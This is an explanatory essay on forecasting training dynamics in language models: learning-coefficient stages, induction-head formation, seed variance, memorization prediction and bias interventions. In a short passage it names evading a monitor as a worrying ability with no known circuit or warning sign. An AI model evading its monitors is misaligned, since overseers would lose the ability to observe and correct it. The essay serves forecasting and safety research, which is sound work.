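Developmental interpretability, the agenda modelled on embryology, was meant to use singular learning theory to detect stages of training. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient (λ), a measure of a network's complexity that Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

The coefficient describes how much room there is around a solution. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and call their volume V. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly as

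V ∝ ε^λ

With one weight and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of that interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first interval tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The contributions of independent weights add up, so a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has a λ of 1.

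A low λ means that a solution leaves many weights free, or nearly free, and is simple in that sense. λ differs from sharpness. A loss of 100w² is a hundred times as curved as w², but λ is 1/2 for both.

The link to stages comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights is roughly e^(−F), with

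F = nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region. The first term measures how well the region fits the data. The second comes from its volume, because after n examples only weights within about 1/n of the minimum are still competitive, and their volume is about n^(−λ).

Suppose that region A has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. With 10,000 examples, F is about 5,092 for A and 5,176 for B, so nearly all the probability is in A, the simpler but less accurate region. The two values of F are equal at about 19,800 examples. Around that point, about 1,000 extra examples move the odds from 100:1 in favour of A to 100:1 in favour of B, so a gradual increase in data produces an abrupt change of solution.

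Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions, so the team moved each checkpoint's weights around with noisy training steps that kept them close to their saved values, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. The more freedom the weights have, the less the loss rises. They marked a stage boundary wherever λ levelled off. The table gives the stages of the language model, which had two layers and about 3 million weights.

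| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | frequencies of token pairs |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads, which rely on those previous-token heads |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

The other transformer learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples, then learned to use them. Later it became worse at handling unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Runs with other seeds had similar stages. Measures based on the Hessian didn't show clear boundaries between the stages in this model.

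These results show that researchers can use λ to identify stages of training without specifying in advance what to look for. They are weaker evidence about what the stages mean, because Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes that coincided with each stage, and they already knew from earlier work that induction heads would form in the language model. With enough measurements, one can probably find something that changes during any long stretch of training. A successful forecast of a stage nobody had studied before would be stronger evidence.

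The older objection still applies. The theory describes Bayesian inference, but a training run follows a single network, which can't jump to a distant region merely because that region has a lower F. Hoogland and colleagues still call the connection between Bayesian inference and training an analogy. The best support they cite is a study by Chen and colleagues (2023), in which very small networks made similar jumps under both.

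Some measurements also conflict with the simplest version of the theory. In the example above, λ rises at the transition. But in the language model λ fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and in the regression model it fell for two stages. This doesn't contradict the formula, because a lower λ at the same loss would also reduce F. But no theory yet explains when a model should become simpler in this way.

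λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training isn't at one. Estimating λ across the checkpoints of the 3-million-weight model took about 200 hours on a GPU. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that needs far fewer samples and works away from a minimum.

### What recurs from run to run

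A sequence of stages seen in one training run is useful for forecasting only if other runs go through it too. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues checked this for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). At many checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

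One of their four tasks was to complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". The models solve it in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice, a second group steers attention away from the repeated name, and a third copies the other name. The copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes. Once the circuit had formed, the three steps stayed much the same until the end of training, and the larger models used a similar procedure.

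Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while others took over. Xu found the same kind of turnover in induction heads. The set of induction heads found early in training already includes two-thirds of the final set, but only about a third of the heads in either set are in both. For example, 20 early heads and 12 final heads could have 8 in common, which is two-thirds of the final heads but only a third of the 24 distinct heads.

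So a description such as "some head copies the remaining name" is much more reliable than one that names the head. This is encouraging for theory, but Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow several procedures. They also studied only one run per size. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that even the layer containing the heads most responsible for working out a word's sense varies with the random seed.

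The runs of van der Wal and colleagues show that a forecast of a model's score could be excellent even if a forecast of its answer to any one question was poor. Within each size, final accuracy was nearly the same for every seed, except in two of the ten 410-million-weight runs, where the loss had spiked during training. But the models often gave different answers to the same question. On two science tests, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-choice questions, 0.5 means giving the same answer roughly 62% of the time.

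It is harder to say whether the models' internal representations converge. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read grammatical and other information from the models' activations. The probes did about equally well across seeds, and the representations changed at a similar pace. The models therefore contained similar information at similar times, but they may have encoded it differently. Simon and colleagues note that the answer also depends on how similarity is measured. Interpretability tools add variation too. According to Biderman and colleagues, sparse autoencoders can find different features when they start from different random weights.

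### Controls and causes

The checkpoint from before training starts (step 0) is useful as a control. Biderman and colleagues point to studies in which sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but it tends to turn similar inputs into similar activations, which preserves patterns in the data. An interpretation that looks equally good at step 0 is therefore little evidence of what the model learned. Van der Wal and colleagues guarded against this by measuring how much more efficiently their probes could read information from a trained model than from the same model at step 0.

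Even a structure that passes this test may not cause the ability that appears with it. Around step 1,000, the Pythia models begin to give non-random answers, and induction heads and several other kinds of head form. Slightly earlier, the models learn to match pronouns to gender and, at about the same time, develop a strong preference for male words. Any of these changes might have led to another, or they might all depend on something else. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a change at step 600 and another at step 900 look simultaneous.

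Besides studying timing, Tigges and colleagues disabled heads and measured how much performance dropped. This shows that the model relies on a head at that particular checkpoint, but not why training produced the head. Comparing seeds, as Saphra does, could help explain that, but the Pythia runs differ too little in timing for the comparison to reveal much.

Researchers can often rule out a common cause only by training another model. In most large runs, for example, the learning rate increases during the early steps, and this increase might have caused the early rise and fall in how well Pythia predicts nonsense text. The published checkpoints all share the same schedule, so comparing them can't test this. Belrose and colleagues trained new versions of two small Pythia models with the increase spread over 14,300 steps, and the curves kept roughly the same shape.

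## Experiments on when an ability appears

Researchers have studied what determines when an ability appears by training models with different settings and seeds, or by encouraging or blocking one structure during training. Induction heads are the best-studied case because researchers know how they work and can detect them automatically.

### Two heads working together

Suppose a model has to predict the next token after "Ann", "Lee", "met" and "Ann". "Lee" is a good guess, because it followed "Ann" last time. A transformer can make this guess with two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, labels each position with the token before it.

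| Position | Token | Label added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | none |
| 2 | Lee | Ann |
| 3 | met | Lee |
| 4 | Ann | met |

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 4 the current token is "Ann", so the head attends to the earlier position labelled "Ann", which is position 2, and raises the probability of the token there, "Lee". An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head needs labels from an earlier layer.

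The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads with two consecutive copies of a random token sequence, so that memorized phrases don't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention during the second copy that goes to the token that followed the current token in the first copy.

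### An abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in-context learning in 34 transformers over the course of training. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to predict what follows. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th.

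In models with two or more layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. The final value was similar across models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. None of this happened in the one-layer model.

The change made some predictions better and others worse. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

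The shared timing was only weak evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had just 15 checkpoints. The models might also have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would help many mechanisms at once. So they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing the current position with a key, a list of numbers computed for each earlier position. In the new version, each key included part of the key before it:

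k′(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

Here j is the position, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that is learned separately for each head. The key for "Lee" now contains some information about "Ann", so one head can do what otherwise takes two. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

They also disabled induction heads in small trained models. In the simplest ones, which had only attention layers, this removed almost all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models and described their evidence there as correlational.

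### Other heads, and abilities that fade

In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that this ability depends mainly on function vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer became much more likely, the head carried information about the task.

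They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Some heads score fairly high as both kinds, so when they disabled one kind, they spared the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then harmed few-example learning about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads harmed it a lot. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads generally mattered more, except in the smaller models, so the disagreement was largely about what to call in-context learning.

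Many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads make the more complex function vector heads easier to learn. One could test this by blocking induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

An ability can also disappear during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes models that could label an item either by reading the answer from examples in the context or by recalling it from their weights. The models first learned to read the context, then slowly lost that skill as they came to rely on their weights instead. Reading the context would have been enough to solve the training task, and the training loss kept falling throughout. An earlier study stopped training after 500,000 steps,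 before the skill peaked, so the skill could have looked permanent.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that models end up using a strategy that combines memory and context. This strategy competes with in-context learning but shares some of its circuits. In their setup, in-context learning could not appear quickly without the slow growth of this hybrid strategy, which later replaced it. They used this explanation to find a setup in which in-context learning lasts.

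*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a similar result in a language model, the 70-million-weight Pythia, whose highest induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens. A forecast of when an ability will appear therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

### An equation for the time of formation

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether a developer could predict the time of formation before training starts. They trained models with many combinations of batch size B, the number of sequences per step, and context size C, the number of tokens per sequence. To each model's prefix-matching score they fitted three straight lines, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. They took the first corner as the time of formation. With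 six Pythia models added, they had 35 models, and the number of training tokens at formation was

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Each step processes B × C tokens, so the number of steps is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size therefore brings formation forward by 23% in steps but delays it by 55% in tokens.

The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986, which makes the equation look more precise than it is. For the configurations in the fit, the equation predicts formation at between about 12 million and 820 million tokens, and across such a wide range even fairly large errors barely lower a correlation. Converting steps to tokens also raises the correlation, because it multiplies both the prediction and the observation by B × C. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit. The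 equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which models they left out, which is still very good for a formula with only two inputs.

Pythia shows how large the errors can be. It has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so

N = 573,800 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

This corresponds to about step 390. Howe examined five public Pythia runs at three sizes and found that the change came later in all of them. At step 512, or 1.07 billion tokens, the highest induction score was only 0.019. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 0.93. The prediction was therefore too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, even though the fit included Pythia models. The definition of formation can't explain all of this error, because the corner marks the start of the rise, and the score had hardly begun to rise at step 512.

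Model size made no significant difference to the number of steps. The six Pythia models are good evidence for this, because they range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and share the same batch and context sizes. A modest effect is still possible, since the 95% interval for a tenfold increase in size runs from 26% fewer steps to 33% more.

Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on text generated with different amounts of repetition. They varied the frequency with which a token recurred in the context and the reliability with which the same token followed it again. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

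reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The same token has to follow about 20% of the time if half the tokens are recurrences, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. In separate experiments on natural text, more repetition made the rise steeper but did not significantly change when it started.

### Success as a matter of chance

The equation gives one time for each configuration, so it can't explain why two runs with the same settings turn out differently. To study such differences, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained transformers from 200 random seeds at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

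This can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90% between the second size and the third. A researcher who trains one model per size could see the jump at any size, or see the ability appear and then vanish in a larger model.

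The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the split is not just an artefact of the scoring rule. They also found a real threshold. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or two heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so they approximated the experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They took a version with half a billion weights, randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data was test questions, most runs scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored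 near zero, and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored roughly 25% or higher. With a model three times as large, every run reached roughly 25% or higher when only 10% of the data was test questions.

The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so a forecast of the loss would not have predicted the split. But the experiment tested how a damaged model relearns an answer format, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining than the addition experiment, where every model started from scratch.

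In another experiment, the seed determined which of two rules a model learned. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences for which the rules gave different answers. With six layers and data that mostly favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 seeds produced models that scored 100%, but some produced models that scored zero because they consistently applied the word-order rule. With three layers, the scores clustered around 70% because the models applied neither rule consistently.

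### Random timing and attention patterns

The seed can affect when an ability appears as well as whether it does. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten seeds at each of the five smallest Pythia sizes. For a given prompt, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was the correct one. On a prompt that required repeating an earlier string, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The timing varied a lot from seed to seed, but larger models succeeded earlier on average.

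This need not conflict with the finding that model size doesn't affect when induction heads form, because the two studies measured different events. A model with an induction head may still fail to complete a particular prompt, which can require several heads and enough confidence in the right answer to outweigh the others. Baherwani and colleagues found that one model could start completing different prompts for the same task at different points in training.

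To find out what had changed when a prompt began to work, researchers recorded where each attention head attended in the first successful checkpoint. They then forced as many as 16 heads in the previous checkpoint to attend to the same positions, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had much of what it needed but was attending to the wrong tokens.

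The test was somewhat easy to pass, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads that helped most. Directing attention to the right place also solves most of a copying task. Their training experiments are more convincing. In one, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the right cells during training, the initial plateau shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

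Longer rows made the right cells harder to find without this help, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads appear after fewer training steps when contexts are longer. They point out that a longer context gives the model more tokens per step and, in natural text, more repeated pairs, but also makes the search harder. In their experiments, the benefits seem to have outweighed the added difficulty.

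Models with more attention heads learned these artificial tasks faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one early. This would explain why larger models tend to acquire abilities earlier, even though the timing still depends partly on chance. They have tested this explanation only on simple abilities and on language models with fewer than a billion weights.

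### Moving the onset of syntax

Copying attention patterns into a saved checkpoint shows what that checkpoint lacked, but not what a model needs in order to learn. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) addressed this by changing how BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, learned grammar.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as those between a verb and its object or an adjective and its noun. In ordinary training, this structure appeared abruptly, along with a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at identifying which of two similar sentences is grammatical. The order was the same in all three seeds. But the amount of structure in a finished model did not correlate with its abilities across seeds, which gave reason to doubt that the structure mattered.

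Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalizes the structure, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Lower is better for the loss, and higher is better for the other two measures.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar test | Other language tasks, after finetuning |
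|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalizing the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, which is good evidence that the improvement normally depends on the structure. But the penalized model still scored 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the structure necessary for grammatical abilities. They acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages a model from attending to useful words, so it may harm the model for reasons unrelated to grammatical structure.

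Rewarding the structure made the loss much worse without improving the grammar score. A developer who knew only that the structure came before the ability might have expected the reward to help. When Chen and colleagues penalized the structure, another strategy appeared at about step 6,000, and they think grammatical attention competes with it.

Lifting the penalty early made the structure form sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, but lifting it late prevented the sudden rise in structure. The worst results came from lifting it while the model was in the middle of learning the other strategy. An intervention can therefore help or harm depending on when it ends, and someone who has only the finished model can't work out the right moment. The advantage of the brief penalty was small, and it was no longer significant after longer training.

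### Warning before the change

The previous-token head has to exist before an ordinary induction head can work, so its appearance might give advance warning that an induction head will form. Howe tested this on two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language, using 30 runs that differed only in their seeds. To count false alarms, Howe added 15 runs in which induction heads could not form, either because the training data contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer.

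The alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10. The ability counted as present once repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 in two consecutive evaluations. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, and the seeds triggered it in almost the same order as they gained the ability, with a correlation of 0.977. None of the blocked runs triggered the alarm.

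An alarm based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave a median of only 50 steps of warning, even though Howe chose the best threshold for it with hindsight. The alarm was detecting the change as it happened, so a high correlation alone does not show that a signal is useful for forecasting.

Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear. The ability appeared within that window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new language.

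The next experiment used a language designed to cause false alarms. In the original language, previous-token heads were useful mainly for induction. In the new one, the previous token also helped predict the next one directly, which made these heads useful even without induction. The alarm went off in each of ten runs where induction could not develop.

In this language, a previous-token head or a slight improvement at copying gave false alarms when used alone as a warning sign, so Howe required both at the same evaluation. The two signs never appeared together in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs where induction developed, the combined signal came a median of 1,900 steps beforehand and ranked the seeds perfectly.

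The fixed delay of 975 steps also turned out to depend on the settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to emergence, so a better rule is

time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 would mean emergence at about step 5,950, with a likely range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe found this pattern after looking at the data, but then fixed the range and tested it at a new learning rate, where it held in all five runs. Nobody has explained why the alarm comes at about 84% of the emergence step, and the figure may differ for other architectures or abilities.

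Public checkpoints show the same order of events. In Pythia, the previous-token score was 0.37 at step 512, when the induction score was still close to zero. Two generations of OLMo models also developed the precursor first. But the checkpoints are too far apart, and there are too few comparable runs, to test the precise timing.

### Abilities with no known mechanism

The evidence on training settings is compatible with the evidence on chance. Batch and context size can change the expected number of tokens before induction heads form by a factor of more than sixty, while the slowest of Howe's 30 seeds took only 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest. A developer could use the equation to make a rough estimate before training, then refine that estimate by watching for the previous-token head. The initial estimate would also have to account for the learning rate, which the equation omits.

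Chance matters more when a model is barely able to learn something, as in the addition experiment. In that case, the best forecast before training is a probability of success. Estimating that probability takes many training runs, but a company normally trains its largest model only once.

The forecast made during training depends on knowing the mechanism behind the ability. Researchers knew to watch for previous-token heads because they already understood how induction heads work. For most abilities that worry people, such as evading a monitor, nobody has identified a circuit, let alone the parts that form before it.

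General warning signs that need no such knowledge have worked poorly so far. Howe tested some on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after fitting its training data. One signal, which didn't need the correct answers, gave 34,200 steps of warning in early tests but failed on new runs. It had largely been detecting which runs Howe had modified. Another alarm, tuned to avoid false alarms in ordinary runs, stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed.

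The false-alarm test would also be difficult to repeat. Howe blocked induction by removing repetition from the data, and recommends that developers build a collection of runs in which other abilities are blocked. But to block the ability to evade a monitor, developers would first have to know which training data or rewards produce it.

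## Predicting memorization, bias and safety-relevant behaviour

Developers also need to know whether a model will recite private data, reproduce a social bias or become harmful after further training. Researchers know of no component in the model that they could track to predict these behaviours, so they have mostly looked for regularities in the behaviours themselves across training runs, model sizes and datasets. They have made the most progress on memorization, partly because they can compare a model's output with its training text.

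### Whether later text sticks better

*Pythia* (2023) started from the hypothesis that a model is more likely to repeat recent training text word for word, because it has had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. The researchers then prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence, and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The paper reports that training order made almost no difference. The number of memorized sequences per batch followed a Poisson distribution, as expected if every sequence had the same small chance of being memorized, regardless of when it appeared in training.

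But an exact-match test misses small effects. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how much training on a text raised the probability the model gave to it. That probability would have risen anyway as the model improved, so they subtracted the change on text the model never trained on, a method economists call difference in differences. Suppose the loss on a batch falls by 0.05 from just before the model trains on it to a later checkpoint, and the loss on held-out text falls by 0.03 over the same period. Training on that batch then accounts for the remaining 0.02.

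They applied this to about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, at 96 points in Pythia's training. The immediate effect of a batch was larger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate. Each batch's effect then faded for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was strongest for the most recent batches. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate increases both the memorization of new text and the forgetting of older text.

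Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the same tendency in both Pythia and OLMo models. The correlation between a sequence's place in the training order and the probability the model gave it was only 0.001 to 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 is about what chance alone produces among 10,000 sequences, so it would be undetectable there, but among a million sequences it is ten times what chance would produce. A model that had trained on nearly the same text in a different order showed almost no correlation. Kuditipudi and colleagues also used the effect to find strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation.

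*Position* presents this as an example of good science, because the hypothesis came first and better methods overturned an initial null result. That seems fair, but the confirmation is qualified, because the effect on a typical sequence is tiny and Lesci and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was not the Pythia team's original explanation. The null result may also have been correct for exact recitation. Text that a model can recite has usually occurred many times at scattered points in training, so the position of any one copy is weak evidence of when the model last saw the text.

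### Which passages a large model will memorize

Average memorization is fairly predictable across model sizes. Lesci and colleagues found that its pattern over training in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model closely resembled that in the 12-billion-parameter one. But a developer worried about a particular medical record needs a forecast for that record, which an average doesn't provide.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways to forecast which sequences the 12-billion-weight model would memorize. One used the sequences a smaller model had memorized, and the other used those an early checkpoint of the large model had memorized. Precision is the share of the forecast sequences that the finished large model also memorized. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized sequences that the forecast included.

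| Source of the forecast | Compute, as a share of the full run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million-weight model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4-billion-weight model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9-billion-weight model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Large model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Large model, middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Large model, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

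If the large model memorizes 1,000 sensitive passages, the 1.4-billion-weight model will have memorized 554 of them and missed the other 446. The misses are the more serious errors, because the developer discovers them only after paying for the full run. A large model will very probably memorize a passage that a small one has memorized, but the developer learns much less when the small model has not memorized it.

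*Position* cites this study for the claim that checkpoints of the large model predict better than smaller, fully trained models, but the published figures no longer support this. An error in the analysis code had inflated the checkpoints' recall, and in the corrected version the 6.9-billion-weight model does better than the checkpoint that used the same compute. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues conclude that neither method works well enough with a reasonable amount of compute, and *Position* still lists the question as an open problem.

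Neither method uses the content of the text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) makes more use of it, with signals that include how easily the base model fits each sequence. In most of its tests, the forecast ranked a memorized sequence above an unmemorized one at least 90% of the time. But the method covers only finetuning, where the developer already has a trained base model. Before pretraining, the developer has no such model, except perhaps an earlier or smaller one.

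### Copies, dilution and timing

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied the causes of memorization in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by continuing training twice from the same Pythia checkpoint, with new passages inserted in only one of the runs. The 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a passage after seeing it once in a batch of 128 sequences. Larger batches weakened this memorization, and Pythia's original training used batches eight times larger.

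About 94% of the sequences that this model could already reproduce verbatim occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. The rest were mostly filled-in templates, slight variants of common text, and patterns such as counting, and the model could sometimes complete them before training on them. An exact-match test therefore partly measures how predictable a text is. In the insertion experiments, later checkpoints memorized longer passages after the same number of exposures, so a model seems to get better at memorizing as it gets better at language.

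In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments over whole pretraining runs. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, and randomly chose how often each appeared, from never to 256 times. Models with 8 billion weights memorized text after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

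In six further runs, they inserted the texts during only part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. These results support the Pythia hypothesis much more directly than a correlation of 0.01 does, at least for repeated text. They also go against the Pythia team's advice that placing sensitive text early would not reduce memorization.

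The number of copies needed to detect memorization depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model with the smaller training set, memorization was detectable in the loss after 4 copies, but word-for-word repetition increased only at 16 or more. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three benchmarks. After 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew all but one detail could pick that detail from a list almost every time, while an attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. Developers can therefore predict whether a change in repetition, dilution or timing will increase or reduce memorization, but they have no formula for the chance that a given passage will leak.

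### From pronouns to a chosen proportion

The Pythia team also ran an experiment on gender bias. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but changed the masculine pronouns to feminine ones. They did this for four model sizes, and for one of them they also repeated the last 21%.

WinoBias, one of the two bias tests, checks whether a model favours the stereotypical pronoun in sentences about occupations. The other, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Bias fell on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-weight model ended up favouring the pronouns that contradict the stereotype.

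Since nothing else in the data changed, this is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect a model's bias. It is weak as a prediction because the team did not forecast the size of the effect or the overshoot. Replacing all the masculine pronouns is also an extreme change, and recently seen text may have extra influence. A developer who wanted a neutral model could not tell from these results how many pronouns to replace or when.

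It is harder still to choose the output proportion in advance, as in the earlier example of an image generator that should match labour statistics. Matching the training data to the target fails if the model amplifies imbalances. A simple model of amplification is

output odds = (data odds)^k

where the odds are the share of women divided by the share of men. If k is 1, the model reproduces the data. If k is greater than 1, it exaggerates them. A text model that had learned the proportions perfectly would behave this way with k = 1.5 if a developer set its sampling temperature to 2/3, a setting that favours likely outputs. The table uses that value.

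| Target share of women | Output if the data match the target | Share needed in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% | 72% |

The developer can rely on the last column only if k is a known constant. *Position* cites work on classifiers by Hall and colleagues (2022), in which amplification depended on how much easier the group was to recognize than the class, and also correlated with the model's capacity and overconfidence. So k probably varies between professions and between model sizes. Suppose a developer measures k = 1.5 on a small model and prepares data with 36% women, aiming for 30% in the output. If k is 2 in the large model, the output will be 24% women.

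Post-training could amplify the imbalance again or reduce it, and changing the images for one profession may affect others. According to *Position*, nobody has measured the relation between data and output across all stages of training. Until someone does, developers can only adjust the proportions, retrain and look at the result.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

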